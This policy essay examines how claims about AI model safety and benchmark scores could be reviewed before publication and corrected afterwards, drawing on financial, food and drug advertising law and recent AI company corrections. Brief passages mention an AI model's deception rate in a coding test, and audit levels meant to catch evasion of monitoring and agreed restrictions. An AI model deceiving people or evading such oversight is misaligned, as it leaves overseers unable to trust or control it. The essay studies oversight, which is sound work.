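Internal approval is fast and inexpensive, but the principal who gives it works for the company that wants to publish the claim. A principal can lose a license for approving a bad advertisement. AI developers' staff have no such license, so they would need another reason to refuse, such as personal liability for signing off on a false claim.

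FINRA also bans most predictions of investment performance. FINRA (2026) proposed relaxing the ban in February. It amended the proposal in June to add a record-keeping requirement and bring it closer to the SEC's standards, according to the Investment Adviser Association's *IAA Urges FINRA to Harmonize Rule 2210 with Marketing Rule* (2026). A similar ban for AI would cover promises about untested models, but it would also stop developers from warning the public about them.

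### The environmental review that Europe shelved

In March 2023, the European Commission proposed that companies prove voluntary environmental claims, such as "climate neutral", before using them. Accredited outside organizations would have verified the evidence, according to Personal Care Insights' *EU Green Claims Directive withdrawal threat sparks political backlash and NGO warnings*. This would have spread the work across many private reviewers instead of giving it to one authority like EFSA.

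The proposal stalled just before it could become law. On 18 June 2025, the largest group in the European Parliament asked the Commission to withdraw it, complaining of "overly complex" procedures (Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Announces Intention to Withdraw EU Green Claims Directive Proposal* (2025)). Two days later the Commission announced that it intended to do so, and the final round of negotiations never took place. Another dispute concerned an amendment about very small businesses. Parliament's negotiators offered to resume talks if the amendment was dropped, according to Packaging Gateway's *EU green claims law shelved amid political backlash*.

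The European Commission has not formally withdrawn the proposed Green Claims Directive and still lists it as pending in its 2026 work program, according to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*. *Green Claims Directive withdrawn*, published by DNV, a company that sells verification services, treats the proposal as dead.

A separate directive, which has applied since 27 September 2026, bans unreliable sustainability labels and vague environmental claims that the seller can't demonstrate (CMS's *The EU Green Claims Directive*). Europe has therefore kept the restrictions on what companies may claim and shelved the advance check. AI legislators could likewise ban an unqualified "safe" without requiring advertisements to be approved before publication.

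### Ratings that need disclosure but no approval

American investment advisers may quote an outside organization's rating without asking permission. Under the SEC's marketing rule, they must state who gave the rating, when, what period it covers, and whether they paid for it. If the rating used a survey, the adviser must reasonably believe the survey made favorable and unfavorable answers equally easy and was not designed to produce a particular result. Shulman Rogers' *SEC Risk Alert Highlights Examination Pratfalls Under the Marketing Rule* (2026) gives the example of a private fund that advertises "top-quartile" performance on a benchmark.

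The SEC considered requiring a designated employee to approve every advertisement but left this out of the final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021). In December 2025, the SEC reported that its examiners had still found shortcomings in how advisers checked ratings and disclosed the details.

Under this rule, a slide quoting Pell would have to include the test date and the fact that Corvane had paid. Corvane would not have to include the number of questions, the language or the margin of error. An AI version of the rule would need to require those too.

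| System | Who reviews | Standard | Time before use | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU health claims | EFSA, then the Commission and member states | Proven cause and effect | Months or years | Expert assessment of every claim | A few hundred clear claims, and 1,548 on hold |
| Drugs with accelerated approval | FDA | Truthful and consistent with the label | 30 days, after the launch period | FDA staff time; delay | Early scrutiny where the benefit is least certain |
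| FINRA advertising rules | A principal; FINRA for riskier material | Fair and balanced | None to ten business days | Compliance staff and filing fees | Every firm has a person responsible |
| EU environmental claims (proposed) | Accredited private verifiers | Scientific evidence | Never settled in practice | Verification fees | Stalled since June 2025 |
| SEC ratings rule | Nobody in advance | Disclosure and a fair survey | None | Checking the rating | Quick, but examiners still find omissions |

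### Three claims about 600 questions

Under a system that borrowed from FINRA and the EU health list, Corvane might get these decisions on claims about Pell's 600-question health test:

| Draft claim | Decision | Who signs it off |
|---|---|---|
| "In June 2026, Pell asked Corvane 4 600 health questions in English and found no harmful answers. Up to 1 in 200 answers to similar questions could still be harmful. Corvane paid for the test." | Permitted, until Corvane changes the model, the filters or the default settings | A named Corvane employee outside marketing, and Pell |
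| "No harmful answers to 600 health questions" | Needs a qualifier beside it: "Pell test, June 2026, English only, paid for by Corvane. The true rate could be up to 0.5%." | The same employee and Pell, after seeing the finished layout |
| "Proven safe for health advice" | Forbidden | Nobody |

The claims need two signatures because neither signer knows everything. Pell can confirm that each claim matches its test, but it may not know that Corvane ran the same test four times in-house and got worse results. The Corvane employee would have to certify that there were no such runs, or disclose them. Corvane would file the two usable claims and the full scope statement with a regulator on the day of publication, and would not have to wait for a reply.

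Approval could not fix the last claim, because the evidence does not support it. Even after a much larger test in several languages, Corvane would have to advertise the result of that test instead of the word "safe".

### Approving the model instead of the claim

Most proposals for an "FDA for AI" would have the government approve the model and give little attention to its advertising. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration might allow risky models to be released only after they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an FDA-style system in October (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026).

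Supporters of approval mainly argue that a dangerous model can do harm before anyone can punish its developer. *Certified Safe* (2024) makes a detailed case for approval, but recommends that governments take several preparatory steps before applying it to frontier models. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) concedes that a model is harder to test than a drug, but proposes starting with cybersecurity, where a model either exploits a software flaw or doesn't. It also argues that a voluntary system can't restrain a reckless developer, because such a developer wouldn't take part.

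Cybersecurity tests are better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because a failed attack may only mean that the tester used poor prompts. A regulator could use such a test to hold back a dangerous model, but would have much less basis for letting a developer advertise that its model can't hack.

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary system. Developers can give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days after he signed it, however, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to them. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6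 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the arrangement is now voluntary in name only.

Critics disagree about whether a formal system would be better. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) argues that mandatory vetting would add little security while harming innovation and competition. The James Madison Institute prefers voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), because a future administration could use an approval requirement as a political weapon. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) also opposes an FDA-style regulator for AI but argues that informal vetting may be worse, since companies have no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation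 for American Innovation, 2026) says the administration itself doesn't seem to know what companies would have to do to satisfy it.

Much of this criticism is about keeping a useful product from customers. Reviewing a claim does far less damage, because the developer can release the model on time and leave one sentence off the launch post until the reviewer has read it. But the complaint about secret standards applies just as strongly to reviewing claims. If Corvane can't find out why a reviewer rejected its slide, it can't write a better one, and it may reasonably suspect favoritism.

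### Grading the audit

Instead of simply approving or rejecting a claim, a reviewer could state how thoroughly it was checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers. It argues that publishing more documents isn't enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and companies shouldn't assess their own work.

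| Level | Duration | Cost | Example of a conclusion, paraphrased | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | In three weeks, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled prompting; anything the company conceals |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | We reproduced the company's own tests, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
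| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered level 4 infeasible. Many of them work for organizations that audit or evaluate AI, so they have an interest in more auditing. But they are unusually frank about what each level would miss.

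For advertising, the difference between levels 1 and 2 matters most. A level 1 auditor largely accepts what the company reports. A level 2 auditor should be able to detect cherry-picked results, such as the one perfect run out of five that Corvane might advertise. If a developer writes "independently audited" without giving the level, customers cannot tell whether anyone checked for unreported runs.

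Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when these no longer hold. An advertisement quoting the finding should lapse at the same time.

California has started building such a system. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws on independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The California State Assembly's analysis of one bill, SB 813, describes minimum standards for complying with California law and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceed its requirements. Companies will want to advertise that their systems meet the advanced standards, so the state should decide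 early what wording they may use.

In November a report commissioned by Newsom recommended going further, with mandatory independent oversight and enforceable safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). AVERI, the auditing non-profit where Brundage works, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on legislation in January.

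### Could reviewers keep up?

Delay is a serious objection to anything like the EU health list, but a weaker one to a ten-day review. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, 2026) warns that even a 30-day government review of models could delay businesses' access to new capabilities. Delaying a claim wouldn't delay access to the model. It would still hurt the developer, because most press coverage comes on launch day and a score that appears two weeks later may get none.

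The number of claims is manageable if reviewers only read them. Suppose five developers each launch four models a year and quote 40 scores per launch. At half a day per claim, two or three full-time reviewers could handle the resulting 800 claims. If the reviewers also had to test the models, 20 audits at level 1 would cost between $6 million and $12 million a year. The developers could easily afford this, but there may not be enough qualified people to do it. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) noted that a review of models before release would probably increase CAISI's workload. Developers also want to hire the people who could read these test logs well.

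The poor quality of many tests is a harder problem. EFSA can demand proof of cause and effect because nutrition scientists broadly agree on what counts as proof. If a reviewer of AI claims demanded proof that a model was safe, hardly any claim would pass. If it accepted the tests developers currently use, it would give official support to some bad ones. The reviewer can avoid both problems by checking only whether a claim goes beyond what the test measured. For example, it can tell that a test in English doesn't support a claim about safety in Portuguese, even without a perfect measure of safety.

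Large companies cope better with approval than small ones. A $300,000 audit is 0.06% of revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and 10% for one that makes $3 million. Access also matters. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House finished its framework for reviewing models in August 2026 and showed it to selected companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. A public list of permitted wording would be much fairer, since a small developer could use it without knowing anyone in government.

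Companies can also advertise the approval itself. According to Londoño, Anthropic said that it had tested its model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. The government then restricted the model anyway, so a customer who had treated those assurances as approval would have been mistaken. The SEC forbids advisers to state or imply that it has approved their performance figures. Anyone who reviews AI claims should impose the same rule, or companies would soon advertise "reviewed by the government" instead of "96% safe."

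### Narrower rules

A rule limited to safety claims would focus on the claims customers are least able to check. Developers could still freely advertise that a model writes good poetry or scores well in mathematics. But they would have reason to replace "safe" with "trusted" or "dependable", so the rule would have to cover what readers understand a claim to mean, as the FTC's does. In the United States, requiring approval for truthful claims would also face the free-speech objections that courts raised in the off-label cases.

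Claims that name an outside evaluator are easier to check before publication, because the evaluator already knows the test and could check a sentence in an hour. It can require this check by contract, without a new law, alongside wording rules like those of MLCommons. Pell might hesitate to reject a customer's slide, but it would risk its reputation by approving a false one. The rule should also cover phrases such as "independently verified", or Corvane could avoid the check by leaving out Pell's name.

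Advance review by a public body seems worthwhile only when a developer bases a safety claim on its own unpublished test, because other checks don't work in that case. Something like FINRA's rule on rankings that firms create themselves would be reasonable. The developer would file the claim and the data ten business days before publication and could publish if it received no response. It could avoid the wait by publishing the test in enough detail for others to check the claim.

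## How can a misleading claim be corrected?

Advance review would miss some misleading claims, and most AI claims get no advance review. Corrections after publication range from an edit that few people notice to a court order for refunds, and the stronger ones usually take longer.

| Remedy | Who can start it | How long it takes | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet edit | The developer | Minutes | People who compare old copies of the page |
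| Marked correction | The developer, often after an evaluator, rival or journalist complains | Days; companies get three business days to take down misused MLPerf results | People who return to the page or read the news |
| Notice to buyers | The developer, or a regulator through a settlement | Months; the FTC gave Workado 180 days from its final order | Customers |
| Corrective advertising | A regulator or a group of states | Four months to six years in the cases below | Much of the audience for the original advertisements |
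| Refunds and penalties | A regulator or state attorney general, usually through a court | Often years | Buyers who get money back, and people who follow the news |

Refunds are especially hard for the FTC to win. If a deceptive claim breaks no specific rule, the agency generally needs a final order against the company before it can sue for refunds, and must then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer that sincerely thought its benchmark table was fair would probably keep the money. California's fines under SB 53 don't require that kind of dishonesty, but they apply only to large developers and mostly concern catastrophic risk.

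### Listerine and the common cold

Listerine's makers had recommended the mouthwash for colds since 1879. In 1972 the FTC charged the manufacturer, Warner-Lambert, with deceiving the public. According to the federal appeals court in Washington, in *Warner-Lambert Co. v. FTC* (1977), the company relied on a four-year study of schoolchildren who gargled with Listerine. For the first two years, the comparison group had no placebo. For the last two, it had colored water that neither smelled nor tasted like Listerine, so the children could tell which group they were in.

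Listerine does kill millions of germs, but those germs are bacteria, and viruses cause colds. The company had measured a real effect but advertised a different one, as happens with many benchmark scores.

In December 1975 the FTC ordered Warner-Lambert to stop making the claim and to state in its advertisements that "Listerine will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity". The FTC also required the sentence to begin "Contrary to prior advertising", but the court removed those words because it saw no need to humiliate a company that might have acted in good faith. It upheld the rest of the order, including rules on type size and a ban on music during the disclosure in broadcast advertisements.

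The D.C. Circuit also approved the FTC's test for corrective advertising, which is whether the advertisements played a substantial role in creating or reinforcing a false belief and whether that belief would persist after they stopped. Judge Roger Robb objected in dissent that the order would burden truthful advertisements for Listerine as a breath freshener.

The order covered the next $10 million of Listerine advertising, about a year's budget according to Time's *Corrective ads for Listerine*. Warner-Lambert had to add a sentence to advertisements it would mostly have bought anyway, rather than pay $10 million as a fine. Stopping advertising would only have postponed this duty.

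The corrections ran for 16 months from 1978, typically as five seconds in the middle of a 30-second commercial. In surveys summarized in *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky et al., 2012), belief in the cold claim fell significantly but remained common. Among Listerine users, 42% thought the company was still promoting it as a cold remedy, and 57% said its supposed medicinal effects were a key reason for buying it, compared with 15% of users of a competing product. The 42% had missed or forgotten the correction, which is a slightly different problem from not believing it.

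### Doan's and Yaz

Doan's is a painkiller sold for backaches. After its owner, Ciba-Geigy, found that the brand had a weak image, it spent about $65 million between 1988 and 1996 on advertisements saying that Doan's was effective for back pain and contained an ingredient that other over-the-counter painkillers lacked. Both claims were true, but together they implied that Doan's worked better than its rivals, and the company had no adequate evidence of that.

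An administrative judge found advertisements for Doan's deceptive but considered corrective advertising too drastic. The FTC overruled him in 1999. Judge Henderson's opinion for the appeals court, *Novartis Corporation and Novartis Consumer Health, Inc., Petitioners, v. Federal Trade Commission* (2000), upheld the agency's decision that August, four years after the campaign had ended. Novartis, which Ciba-Geigy had become through a merger, had to disclose that no evidence showed Doan's to be more effective than other painkillers for back pain. The disclosure had to run for at least a year and until the company had spent an average year's advertising budget, or roughly $8 million. Broadcast commercials of 15 seconds or less were exempt.

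The FTC's main evidence that the belief persisted was a survey done six months after the campaign. It found that 77% of Doan's users, and 45% of people who knew of the product but didn't use it, thought it was better than other brands for back pain. Henderson called the evidence "thin and somewhat fragmentary" but sufficient. People tend to prefer the brand they use, so the 45% is stronger evidence than the 77%. The survey came before the correction, and it is hard to find a published study of whether the disclaimer changed anyone's mind.

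The correction for Yaz, a contraceptive pill made by Bayer, was much faster. In October 2008 FDA objected that two television commercials overstated the pill's benefits for mood and acne and played down its risks. By February 2009 Bayer had agreed with 27 states to spend $20 million on corrective advertising and to submit its Yaz commercials to FDA in advance for six years. In the new commercial, an actress told viewers that "The FDA wants us to correct a few points in those ads." The states could act quickly because Bayer was already under a court judgment over its marketing of another drug. The $20 million was roughly 3% of Yaz's 2008 US sales, which were about $616 million.

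### How far does a correction undo the first impression?

A false claim can keep influencing people after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still blamed the paint when asked about the thick smoke. They did so less often if the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson.

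Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies on correcting false information and found that corrections reduced its influence but did not fully remove it. Corrections worked less well when the original source was credible, when people had heard the claim several times, or when the correction came late. They worked better when they came from the source of the error.

An experiment on drug advertising suggests that corrective advertisements can work. Aikin, Southwell and colleagues (2017) showed more than 6,000 overweight or obese adults a misleading commercial for an invented weight-loss drug, then a corrective one after delays of up to six months. The corrective commercial changed what people thought about the drug's benefits and risks, and the length of the delay made little difference to most of the results. However, the participants saw the misleading commercial in a study and had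 not heard its message repeated for months.

Nobody seems to have run this kind of experiment on AI scores. But the evidence suggests that Corvane should replace its "96% safe" claim with something specific, not just withdraw it. A bank that reads "without our input filter, Corvane 4 refused 82% of fraud requests in English" has a new number to use. Corvane should also publish the correction itself, in the places where it made the claim, because most customers won't see it if only Pell publishes it.

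### How AI companies have corrected their claims

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the FrontierMath problems. The released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had used more computing power and an earlier set of questions, and its staff said it had tuned the released model for everyday use. Its original chart had also shown a lower score close to Epoch's. OpenAI could therefore defend the 25% figure, but a customer who bought access to o3 because of that figure got a different model from the one OpenAI had tested.

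OpenAI has been quicker to correct errors that anyone can see. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a chart listed the model's rate of deception in a coding test as 50%, while the launch blog post listed it as 16.5%. Sam Altman acknowledged a "mega chart screwup" the same day. That October, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician who keeps a list of Erdős's problems pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in the literature, and Weil deleted the post. Deleting it kept new readers from seeing the claim there, but didn't tell earlier readers what was wrong.

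Companies also correct the technical document without changing the headline claim. Six days after launch, OpenAI expanded the caveats about its planted-flag test in the GPT-6 Astra system card, but the launch post still called Astra the world's most "aligned" model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous use, and then took a less favorable view of its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but it was in a 186-page document that few readers of the earlier rating would have opened.

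### METR and the factor of two

METR has corrected Anthropic's public claim about how much AI had sped up the company's research. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was significant but less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

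The difference between 1.97 and 2 would normally be trivial, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. A reader of the public sentence would have assumed that Anthropic was comfortably below the threshold.

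METR's conclusion that the report understated the acceleration seems fair, because Anthropic had told METR, but not the public, that the factor might already exceed two. Anthropic's sentence may still have been literally true, and the company can say that it matched its best estimate.

Anthropic's response was mostly conciliatory. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a letter to a House of Commons committee on 4 December, the head of Anthropic's British and Irish office said the company broadly agreed with METR's assessment of the acceleration (White, 2026). White refused to give the committee the unredacted assessment and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The letter did not address METR's separate review of the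 August report, and it isn't clear that Anthropic has changed the sentence in that report.

Investors got an updated statement sooner. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in its securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. METR had published its findings five days earlier, though they may not have been the reason for the change.

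The correction has its own uncertainty. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. When it included other developers' models in its analysis of benchmark scores, it got 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, although METR was describing what would not surprise it rather than reporting a statistical result. An evaluator that corrects a developer should therefore supply a short summary of its own finding that others can quote without distorting it.

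### The product may be gone

An order to correct a claim about an AI model could easily arrive when nobody sells that model any more. METR's review came 12 weeks after the risk report, which is fast by legal standards, but OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra in less time. Listerine's formula, by contrast, had not changed since 1879, so a correction in 1978 still described the product on sale.

Most of the attention also comes at launch. If 80% of a launch post's readers arrive in the first week, even a perfect correction posted on the eighth day can reach at most 20% of them unless the developer publicizes it.

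A late correction can still be useful, because customers may apply what they came to believe to the company or its next model. In the Anacin painkiller case, expert witnesses cited by the FTC (1981) thought people remember specific advertising claims for three to nine months, but the beliefs they form can last much longer. A bank's staff might forget the 96% figure and still think of Corvane as the safe supplier.

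The D.C. Circuit discussed an older case that resembles a model update. For 60 years, Royal Baking Powder had advertised that its powder contained cream of tartar instead of phosphate. When cream of tartar became expensive, the company switched to phosphate, removed the old claim and kept nearly the same label. The FTC ruled that it had to tell customers about the change. If a developer advertises a model's test results for years and then puts a cheaper model behind the same product name, it could face the argument that it must tell customers too.

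### Arranging the correction in advance

Corrections would be faster if the developer and the evaluator agreed before launch on how to make them. Pell's contract with Corvane could give Pell a right of reply. Whenever Corvane quoted Pell's result, Pell could send a statement of up to 100 words, and Corvane would have to display it beside the quotation within two business days of receiving it.

METR's work shows that the terms of a reply matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text (METR, 2026). This kind of sign-off prevents a bad summary but does not cover the launch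 post. The best arrangement was probably for a 2025 pilot report on misalignment risk, which Anthropic released together with an internal review and one by METR, so that readers could see any disagreement on the first day.

Evaluators that depend on developers for access may hold back harsh replies to misleading claims, as METR's admissions about its own reports suggest. If the main evaluators all insisted on the same clause, a developer could not avoid it by choosing a more accommodating evaluator.

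A public register could link each claim to its evidence. Corvane's entry would contain the claim's exact wording, the scope statement, the date and a status (current, corrected or expired). Cotra (2026) points out a serious difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*: companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify. This would limit what a register could do for a claim like "low risk", but much less for one like "refused 480 of 500 requests". A register could start with numerical claims and those that name an evaluator. Journalists could also use it to check a score before repeating it.

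Entries should expire when the model changes or when somebody finds a serious flaw in the test. If a benchmark's owner discovered that an agent could pass 38% of the tasks by doing nothing, the register could mark every score on that benchmark at once. Some products are updated so often that letting claims expire with every update would leave their developers with no valid claims. Developers could keep a claim current by rerunning the test, or an agreed part of it, after each update that might affect the result. This would be cheap for 600 health questions but expensive for a study that needs lawyers to grade hundreds of memos.

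Developers should also keep a dated change log on the page that makes the claim. A useful entry would be "14 June: refusal rate corrected from 96% to 82%. The first figure relied on a filter that some customers don't have." With such a log, readers wouldn't have needed archived copies to learn that OpenAI had changed Astra's hallucination rate twice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already has a section on changes to the company's safety policy since the previous report, including its threshold for automated AI research. A serious error also needs a correction as prominent as the original claim, as the FTC required for Listerine.

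METR has found a good way to keep criticism on record after it leads to a revision. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion for other reasons. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published one review of the original and another that accounted for the expected changes, and recommended that readers use the first (METR (2026)).

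None of these measures would reveal a test that the developer never disclosed. An employee usually has to report it. SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious safety risks, but not an engineer who knows that marketing picked the best of five runs on a fraud test. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, but only for violations of securities law. Pell could fill part of the gap by requiring Corvane to let its employees tell Pell about unreported runs without breaching their confidentiality agreements. But if only three people knew about the other four runs, Corvane could probably guess who had talked.
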